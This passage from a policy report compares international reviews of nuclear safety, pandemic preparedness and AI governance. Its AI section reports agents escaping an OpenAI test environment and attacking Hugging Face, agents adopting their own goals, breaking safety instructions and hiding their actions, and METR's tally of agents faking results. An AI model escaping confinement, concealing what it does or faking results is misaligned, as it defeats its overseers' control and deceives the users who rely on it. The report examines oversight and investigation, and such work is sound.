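Britain argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant under Article 4 of the convention. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting, which it said could undermine the whole review process. Grossi, by contrast, used his opening speech to urge delegates to focus on technical matters and deal with geopolitical disputes elsewhere.

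Neither approach could resolve the dispute. The parties adopt the summary report by consensus, so Russia could block any text that rejected its claim. The final version says that one party had lost control of a nuclear installation, but that paragraph does not name Ukraine. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about reporting on the plant. Canada and its allies had worked to get the war mentioned at all in the summary and in the reports on individual countries.

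Technical reviewers can explain why a reactor needs a reliable power supply, but they cannot make an army leave the plant or let Ukrainian inspectors back in to restore independent regulation. The convention does not give the other parties that power either.

The IAEA has kept its own experts at the plant, which the review meeting could not do. They give other governments information that does not depend on either side's national report. But unlike a regulator, they cannot order an operator to make repairs or shut down a reactor. In January 2026 Grossi was still calling for a secure electricity supply to all nuclear sites, according to Global Issues' *UN watchdog warns Ukraine war remains world's biggest threat to nuclear safety* (2026). The convention's parties will next meet in April 2029, and if Russia still occupies Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine will again have to report on a plant that its inspectors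 cannot enter.

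## Pandemic preparedness: reviews, scores and what happened in COVID-19

COVID-19 tested pandemic preparedness in almost every country at once, whereas the Fukushima accident tested the reviews of one country's nuclear plants. Between 2016 and 2019, outside experts had scored at least 96 countries on their ability to handle an outbreak, and in October 2019 a separate index ranked nearly every country. The virus reached almost all of them within months, so researchers could compare the scores with the deaths that followed.

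### What the Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations are the main legally binding rules on outbreaks that may cross borders. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted them in 1969 and rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. New versions bind every member that does not reject them within a set period, so they need less active consent than an ordinary treaty.

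Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency. It must also maintain "core capacities", such as laboratories, disease surveillance and health controls at ports and airports. If it restricts travel or trade much more than WHO advises, it has to explain why. The Regulations set no penalty for breaking these rules.

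Governments also report on their own core capacities every year. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* describes the early response as unsatisfactory. By the end of 2014, two years after the original deadline, only about a third of states said they had the required capacities. Ebola was then spreading through West Africa, and a committee reviewing the Regulations advised WHO to supplement self-reports with outside evaluation.

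The self-reported scores were somewhat informative. The same article cites a study covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher score was associated with 14–20% fewer infectious threats crossing borders. But outsiders could not check the scores that ministries gave themselves.

### How a Joint External Evaluation works

WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016. It drew on a tool developed by the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership launched by the United States. Governments must submit a yearly self-report, but they decide whether to invite an external evaluation.

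Experts from several ministries first score their country on a standard list of indicators, covering subjects from immunisation to emergency operations. A team of foreign specialists from WHO, other governments and international organisations then visits for about a week to read documents, inspect sites and question their local counterparts. The two groups discuss each score, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), and agree on priorities for improvement. WHO publishes the report.

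The government is then supposed to turn the findings into a costed national action plan. WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026) counts 195 self-reports, 20 external evaluations and 22 new or updated national plans in 2025. At 20 a year, evaluating every country once would take about ten years.

A bad score brings no penalty, but an evaluation can help a poorer country get money, an incentive that rich countries don't have. More than 40 countries have used WHO's related benchmarks to plan, estimate costs and write funding proposals. The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, offered $500 million in its third call for proposals.

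The Global Health Security Index assesses countries without needing their invitation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist's research arm, using public information on 195 countries. It scores each country out of 100 on prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms and general risk. In 2019 the United States came first with an overall score of 83.5.

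### Did the scores predict deaths?

Both tools performed poorly in early comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared their scores with the time each country took to detect its first case and with its deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated with each other, at 0.82 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Their correlations with deaths were weak, at 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the evaluations, and in the opposite of the expected direction, with slightly more deaths in countries rated as better prepared. Most published tests of the Index reached similar conclusions, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

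A later study, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, used regression analysis on 96 countries evaluated between 2016 and 2019, whose average score was 2.70 out of 5. Scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly, but countries with higher scores had lower death rates from other infectious diseases, which suggests that the evaluations measured something useful. Progress on hunger, education, and work and economic growth was associated with better COVID-19 outcomes. The study recommends revising the tool.

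Several things could hide a real benefit of preparedness:

- **Age.** COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations.
- **Reporting.** A country with good laboratories and death records counts more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness can make its figures look worse.
- **Exposure.** Wealthy countries with busy airports tended to import the virus early, before doctors knew how to treat it.
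- **Political decisions.** Governments with similar capacities closed borders, ordered lockdowns and bought vaccines at different times.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for the first two and reached a more favourable result. It compared countries' Index scores with their death rates 300 days after the first reported case, holding national income constant. The table shows how the death rate changed with each 10% increase in the score. A ratio below 1 means countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

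| Death rate used | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for uncounted deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for uncounted deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, but the range of uncertainty reaches 1.00, which would mean no effect. After 100 days, the same difference in score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower. Among the external evaluation scores, those for detection were most strongly associated with deaths. The corrections are estimates, and a comparison between countries cannot show that raising a country's score would save lives.

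The link between Index scores and deaths also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, which are more alike than countries in a worldwide sample. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. This fits the idea that the first wave depended heavily on where the virus happened to arrive. But the sample was small, and with several possible end dates it is easy to find one that makes the Index look good.

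Even the favourable estimates are small compared with the differences between individual countries. By mid-2021 the United States had recorded about 1,800 COVID-19 deaths per million people, while New Zealand, 35th in the Index, had recorded about 5. New Zealand's remote island location made it easier to close the border, but its government still had to decide to do so. The scores probably captured some real capacity, but they were a poor guide to which governments would control a pandemic.

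### Why prepared countries did badly

An assessment tool may measure the wrong capacities, such as whether a country has an emergency law rather than whether people will trust the officials who invoke it. WHO acknowledged in 2022 that existing tools left out important aspects of governance and finance. Better indicators could correct some of these problems.

Governments may also fail to act on the recommendations. The first external evaluations took place only four years before the pandemic, and many countries lacked the money to carry out their plans. Countries that don't act on the recommendations need money and follow-up more than a new questionnaire. But their inaction cannot explain why the scores predicted deaths so poorly, because a country that ignored its evaluators would have kept its low score and then done badly, as the score predicted.

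Finally, a government may have the capacity to respond and not use it. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, the highest level of alert then available. The Herald's *WHO urges stronger public health emergency preparedness* quotes the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's director-general set up, as finding that "February 2020 was a lost month". Reviewers could have recorded good laboratories and detailed plans in many of the countries that waited to act. A score from 2018 could not show how a particular president or prime minister would react two years later.

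Exercises and reviews of real outbreaks come closer to testing performance. WHO has been studying whether 17 African countries could review past outbreaks against the "7-1-7" target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to begin an effective response. Such reviews show how quickly the system worked in practice, but only in small outbreaks, when leaders rarely have to choose between public health and the whole economy.

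In May 2026 the Independent Panel (2026) called for monitoring that puts outcomes ahead of compliance with procedures. Such monitoring would suit frequent diseases such as cholera, but a pandemic might come only once in several decades, so there will seldom be an outcome to measure until it is too late to prepare.

### Asking presidents and prime ministers to take part

The Universal Health and Preparedness Review is meant to involve the head of government, whereas an external evaluation generally involves officials up to the health minister, according to WHO's *Technical Considerations for the Universal Health and Preparedness Review* (2022). The Central African Republic and Benin proposed the idea, modelled on the UN's human rights review, and WHO's director-general announced it in November 2020.

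The president or prime minister chairs a national commission that includes other ministers, members of parliament and representatives of civil society. The health minister leads a smaller group that drafts the national report. WHO compiles a profile of the country from existing data, and its senior managers visit to discuss the main gaps with the country's leaders. The commission then approves the report, so the government under review has the final word on its contents.

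Other states take part in the second stage, the global peer review. In the 2022 design, a commission of experts examined the national report before a commission of states did. The working methods in WHO's *Universal Health and Preparedness Review* (2024) mention only a panel representing three states, although any WHO member can ask questions and outside organisations can comment in writing. Under the rules, the review should respect sovereignty and avoid "naming-and-shaming". WHO intended each country to repeat the process every five years, but progress is checked in between only if the country requests it.

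States held the first peer review in Geneva in February 2024. Chungong (2024), in *Update on Universal Health and Preparedness Review (UHPR)*, reports that a panel from Cameroon, Luxembourg and Sierra Leone reviewed the Central African Republic, Portugal and Thailand. More than 180 people attended in person or online.

By January 2025 only eight countries had completed the national stage, and just the three from Geneva had gone on to peer review, according to a summary by the People's Health Movement (2025), a network of health activists. Luxembourg received its high-level visit in November 2025, Sri Lanka agreed to take part, and WHO planned a second global peer review for 2026. No major power has gone through the national stage.

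African governments were expected to be among the most enthusiastic about the reviews, but only five had completed the national stage by January 2025. WHO's African region expects 80% of its members, or about 38 countries, to take part by 2030. WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress Report on the Status of Country Engagement and Implementation* (2024) attributes the limited progress to countries being slow to volunteer and to uncertain funding for the reviews. It also notes that countries get no initial funding to carry out the resulting priorities.

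The best evidence of a benefit comes from Sierra Leone, which credits the review with helping it set up a national public health agency and obtain money from the Pandemic Fund. A meeting with the head of government could plausibly speed up a law, though Sierra Leone might have passed this one anyway. The People's Health Movement objects that the evidence of success comes largely from the participating governments and does not show that those governments would respond better to an outbreak.

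### The board that warned in 2019

WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic. Its members are political leaders, agency heads and experts, and it assesses the world's preparedness as a whole. Governments do not approve its reports and have no duty to respond to them.

In September 2019 the board warned in its first annual report that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, and that the world was not prepared. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The board had plainly warned governments about the right kind of danger, though it had not foreseen that particular outbreak and many scientists had long expected something similar. Governments had little time to act on the advice, and nobody was responsible for making them try.

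GPMB's latest assessment, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), concludes that the world is not safer than it was a decade ago. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board, whose mandate ends in 2026, wants governments to create a permanent, independent body to monitor pandemic risk.

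The board, the Independent Panel and two other organisations ran a survey on monitoring that supports the case for a permanent body. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) describes current monitoring as fragmented, underfunded, largely voluntary or self-reported, and insufficiently independent. It also finds few incentives to comply and little follow-up. The organisers have an interest in more monitoring, but the small number of external evaluations and peer reviews supports much of their criticism. A permanent body could track neglected recommendations. But unless governments had to answer it, its warnings could meet the same response as the 2019 warning.

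### The amended Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, one of two sets of legal changes that governments negotiated after COVID-19, took effect for most WHO members on 19 September 2025. They add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and commit states to work together on access to vaccines and other health products. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stresses that the amendments give WHO no new powers. A new committee of states will help governments carry out the Regulations but cannot punish them for failing to do so.

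In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. It covers disease prevention, health workers, research, supply chains and technology sharing. It could also have given peer review a legal basis, since a draft from October 2023 would have required the parties to establish a global peer review mechanism by 31 December 2026, with accountability among its aims.

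Governments did not keep that article, which was missing from the negotiating text's list of contents by April 2025. The preparedness review remains voluntary. In January 2024 the WHO Executive Board's *Universal health and preparedness review* (2024) had already recommended continuing the review as a pilot that would not duplicate existing tools. Parties to the agreement will have to submit reports, but the World Health Assembly left the content, format and frequency of those reports for later preparatory work.

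The treaty is not in force either. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, countries cannot sign it until the assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic.

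Governments had hoped to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who an expert advisory group should report to (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given what was at stake. That month, one of the treaty's original architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). After another round of negotiations in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

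In December 2026, therefore, only one of the two instruments, the amended Regulations, has legal force. External evaluations can help governments meet the Regulations' requirements, and the preparedness review can draw political attention to what is missing. Both can go ahead without the treaty, but governments have not responded to its slow progress by making either one compulsory.

### What changed when the United States left

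The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. Before leaving, it stopped negotiating the Pandemic Agreement and did not take part in the vote on it. In July 2025 it also rejected the amendments to the Health Regulations, as every member has the right to do.

The most immediate effect was financial, because the United States had been WHO's largest contributor. The other members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than planned, even after agreeing to pay higher dues. External evaluations and preparedness reviews need money for staff and travel, and the African region was already short of funds for them.

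Even before the American withdrawal, no review could compel the United States to act. The country had volunteered for an external evaluation in 2016 and came first in the 2019 Index, but neither ensured a good response to COVID-19. The withdrawal deprives other countries of a regular channel for information and a large source of expertise, including for evaluations elsewhere. The United States has turned to health agreements with individual countries, which may fund laboratories but do not give all governments the same information.

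The Pandemic Agreement, if it enters into force, will not bind the United States, where several of the largest vaccine makers are based. Those companies could still join the pathogen-sharing system, because their obligations would come from contracts with WHO. But the US government will not have promised to let them export vaccines in an emergency.

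## Artificial intelligence: expert panels, joint testing and proposals for state review

Reviewers of pandemic preparedness can measure governments against binding health regulations, but as of December 2026 no global treaty covers catastrophic risks from AI. AI companies hold much of the evidence about those risks and know best how they built and tested their models. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether its safeguards are fully in place.

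Review and expert bodies could assess the science of AI, test particular systems, and examine what governments do. Governments have made the most progress on assessing the science. Some have also tested AI systems together, but hardly anyone reviews the governments themselves.

### The UN's scientific panel

Governments promised to create an international scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the UN General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025 as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel produces an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects in between. It does not cover military uses.

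The UN Secretary-General recommended the panel's 40 members (UN News, 2026), and the General Assembly confirmed them all in February 2026 (Arab News, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026). The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and they do not represent their governments. Of the four questions used earlier to compare hybrid bodies, governments have a say only in who is appointed. The members write and approve the reports, and nobody has to respond to them.

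Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had written its preliminary report in about a month and a half (United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*). The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but may be too late by the time they have it (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic".

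The report reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Seeking agreement can therefore make a report cautious even when no government edits it.

A reporter asked why the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had not recommended an international body to examine new models before companies release them. The other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, replied that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Governments were to discuss policy the following week in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

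The panel's first brief came sooner. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 21 September, about ten weeks later, the panel published an unedited version of its assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), acknowledges an obvious lesson about neglected cybersecurity. But the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems.

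Ten weeks is very fast for an international scientific body, and the climate panel has spent longer than that negotiating its timetable. But the UN panel's job is to bring together existing research, so a brief like this depends heavily on what companies and outside investigators have published.

### A second assessment with the same chair

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it too. The table compares the two.

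| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| What do governments do? | Confirm the members through the General Assembly | Nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts |
| Who has the final say on the text? | The members | The chair and writers |
| What does it cover? | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
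| How often does it appear? | Yearly, with briefs in between | About yearly (January 2025 and February 2026), with shorter updates |

More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated people to the Safety Report's advisory panel, so governments can comment on a draft before publication. They cannot do this as governments at the UN panel. Companies can also comment, since the outside reviewers have included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But neither governments nor companies can veto a finding.

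Governments now have two fast, independent assessments instead of the slow and fast pair that Pouget and colleagues recommended. The UN panel adds a much wider membership and a formal link to the General Assembly, which matters to countries that had little part in the AI summits. But the two reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Governments also don't approve either report line by line, as they do with climate summaries, which makes those summaries hard for them to disown.

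### Criticism of the UN panel

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is concerned that governments may ignore findings they had little part in producing. He raised this concern, among others, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published three weeks before the preliminary report. The developing countries had wanted a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

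Oweke also pointed out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry. The founding resolution did not set out how the panel should decide on its working methods, whereas at the climate panel a meeting of all member governments settles matters such as conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. Oweke added that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

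According to the press release on the September brief, the panel's secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. This addresses interference by UN officials, which also worried governments, but not the members' ties to industry. Excluding those four members would have removed one conflict of interest, but also knowledge that few people outside the companies have. A published rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion would limit the conflict while keeping that knowledge on the panel.

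In the Tech Policy Press article *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's language, comparing official definitions of AI since 2019. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither human designers nor where a system's objectives come from. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this definition will overlook the people responsible. He also argues that warnings about extremely powerful AI help the industry by advertising its products.

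Definitions do spread. The one in the European Union's AI Act, for example, closely follows the OECD's revised wording. The report's definition could be better, but it has not kept the panel from discussing what developers do. The same report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, as Salvaggio acknowledges. At the launch two weeks before his article, Bengio said that the technology "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The September brief also criticised the way companies train agents.

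### What governments have tested together

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In 2024 some of them formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

The network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, tested the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up information about a text it had been given. A second exercise tested the safeguards of two models, one from Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages. Anyone could download all three models, so the institutes did not need privileged access.

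In July 2025 the network reported on a third exercise, which covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The participants used public test tasks and both downloadable and closed models. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to decide whether any particular agent was safe.

This is useful because the same model can do well or badly depending on the tasks and conditions, so two governments that test differently cannot easily rely on each other's results. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated tests. But shared methods do not give every member access to the most capable unreleased models.

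Individual institutes have sometimes had that access. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' permission. Britain's institute has since published findings on more than 30 advanced systems. A smaller country without such agreements must rely on the larger institutes or wait until a company releases its model. Testing after release may be too late if the danger is that someone steals the model or that it escapes during development.

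### METR's six days at OpenAI

The first outside scrutiny of the Hugging Face incident came from researchers rather than governments. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August 2026, the same day as an analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, led the outside investigation. OpenAI had given METR access on terms the two agreed, and the table summarises what METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses about those terms.

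| | What the investigators got | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Only three investigators |
| Records | About 1,300 logs of agents' actions and reasoning | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model | No use of the main model in the incident |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions | Nothing on the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies |
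| Publication | A public report that could describe the terms of access | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit. After the investigators noted gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of logs, and they revised their findings substantially. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI's willingness to extend the investigation is some evidence that it wanted more than publicity.

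METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse the logs. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but could not rule it out.

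METR was unusually frank about its incentives. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that this had influenced their decisions about editing and redactions, but stood by their conclusions. According to the front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted in the text. Other reviewers could include a similar statement to show readers whether secrecy has affected the findings, without revealing the confidential information.

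As with the laboratory visits under the Biological Weapons Convention, the host controlled access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. For the worst cases, METR wants more access, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigation, running the models involved and examining their training data.

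One reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further. The reader argued that if companies will not voluntarily give investigators the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents. This would remove METR's dilemma, since a company could not respond to criticism by refusing to allow another investigation. But a national law would apply only to companies within that country's jurisdiction, and other governments would still depend on what the investigators could publish.

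### Does anyone review governments?

There appears to be no established peer review of governments' own records on catastrophic AI risk. The UN panel studies the technology, the testing network studies models, and METR studied one company's agents.

In a review of states, governments would ask one another different questions. At the panel's launch, a reporter mentioned that the American government had just allowed two advanced AI models back on the market after earlier removing them. In such a review, other governments could have asked what danger American officials had found, who had tested the models and what had changed. They could also ask China about its safety assessments, or any government about the AI its own agencies use.

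Some existing arrangements come close to state review of AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires its parties to report on how they carry it out, but the treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helps countries assess how ready they are to apply its recommendation on AI ethics. Neither arrangement was designed to examine how a government handles a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

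Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 report also assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth had them for limiting risks when systems go into use. The report's research team, rather than other governments, made the assessments, and it warns against treating the results as a ranking. Like the Global Health Security Index, this method doesn't need a government's permission, but it can miss whatever a government keeps secret. COVID-19 also showed that having the right arrangements on paper is a poor guide to whether leaders will use them.

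The OECD's reporting framework for advanced AI, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, opened in 2025. Organisations that develop advanced AI volunteer to answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and deal with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare organisations and notice when one avoids a question. The framework relies on self-reporting and does not require governments to account for their own conduct. A separate OECD framework suggests what a report on an individual AI incident should contain.

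### A proposal based on trade and human rights reviews

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2025), an earlier report for the World Internet Conference, proposes something closer to peer review. It calls for regular public evaluations of whether countries and international organisations follow AI rules, carry out their policies and deliver promised aid. The results would affect a country's reputation, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh hope this would discourage governments from leaving.

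The model for these evaluations is the World Trade Organization's review of trade policy. The government under review and the WTO secretariat each write a report, and the other members then question the government. The four largest traders face a review every three years and smaller ones less often. A similar rule for AI would concentrate attention on the countries with the most advanced systems. But the trade review exists mainly for transparency. The WTO settles legal disputes through a different procedure, so copying the review alone would not give anyone the power to enforce AI rules.

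The proposal adapts the UN's human rights review by having governments hold hearings on how international bodies make major decisions about AI. The hearings would let poorer countries object to rules they had little part in writing. The proposal also mentions the nuclear safety convention's peer review as a model for a future UN platform, which might gradually gain binding powers through treaties.

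Its recommendations do not specify who would review a country, what evidence reviewers could demand or what would happen if a government refused. The contributors also include staff from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies whose products such rules would affect. Still, the proposal is notable because it came from a conference based in China with a co-leader at the University of Cambridge. A plan that only American and European experts supported would have less chance of being accepted in Beijing.

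The World AI Cooperation Organization might eventually host such reviews. China proposed the organisation, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found it. Its stated purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development, but it is unclear whether it will review its own members.

### A treaty with inspectors

Other researchers doubt that review would be anywhere near enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop companies and governments from building AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such a system would probably cause human extinction.

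An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The main restriction would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Projects using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the ban would have applied to it.

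Verification would focus on computer chips. Training advanced AI requires thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments could track new chips and search for those already in use. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Like the rule on separate ballast tanks in oil ships, this rule would let inspectors check physical equipment instead of having to judge intentions.

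Unlike peer review, the plan proposed by Scher and colleagues would not let a government choose which data centre the inspectors saw, and countries that broke the rules could face sanctions or action to disrupt their projects. The plan would also have much greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also restrict some research, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of calculations.

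They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. Reviews could help with the early stages, for example by showing which governments know where their chips are. But a government might also volunteer for a review to delay inspections, as some states feared would happen with biological weapons.

### Why the White House Accord is not peer review

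The United States has chosen a voluntary approach with companies. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for all AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are settled.

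The accord creates no legal duty, but ignoring it could hurt a company that needs the administration's goodwill. Good auditors could learn things that the UN panel and foreign governments cannot, especially if they can see unreleased models and internal incident reports. Their usefulness depends largely on who chooses them, whether they can publish their findings and what happens after a bad result.

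Audits of these six companies, however good, would show only whether the companies control their risks. In a peer review of the United States, other governments would examine whether American officials set sensible rules, checked the audits and acted on them. The Trump administration has begun to arrange checks on AI companies but has not accepted any on itself, and the accord gives other governments no part in the process. In nuclear power, operators review one another's plants, but governments still have to answer questions about their regulators under the safety convention.

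Audit results could still be useful in a review of states. A government could summarise what auditors had found in its country and what its regulators had done about the most serious problems. It would not have to publish a model's weaknesses to do so.

### What a review of states would have to solve

Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects of peer review. Details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and details of its training could help competitors. The UN panel's remit excludes military uses, though the most capable systems may greatly interest armed forces. Reviewers could discuss sensitive evidence in private and publish their conclusions, much as the OECD's bribery group does. They could also adopt METR's practice of stating whether redactions had removed anything important. Neither method would help if a government hid a whole project.

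A review also has to keep up with the technology. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued through a three-year cycle like the nuclear convention's, the tasks would be between 35 and 500 times as long by the end. A report from the start of the cycle would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. Regular reviews could cover matters that change more slowly, such as a regulator's powers and budget, while a serious incident could trigger a short special review within weeks.

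Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because so many of the experts work for a few companies. An AI review could treat developers' staff as witnesses rather than members, much as the ozone committees treat manufacturers. It could also pay its investigators from a common fund so they would not need free computing from the company they were studying. Government reviewers have conflicts too, since a state may want to protect its leading company or learn a rival's secrets.

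The hardest problem is that the countries that matter most can refuse to be reviewed. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%, so a review without them would miss about 90% of that computing power. Other countries could still improve their incident reporting and their controls on chips, but they could not make an unsafe American or Chinese model safe. The United States has already voted against the UN panel's membership and left many international bodies, so the threat of a damaged reputation may not persuade it to take part.

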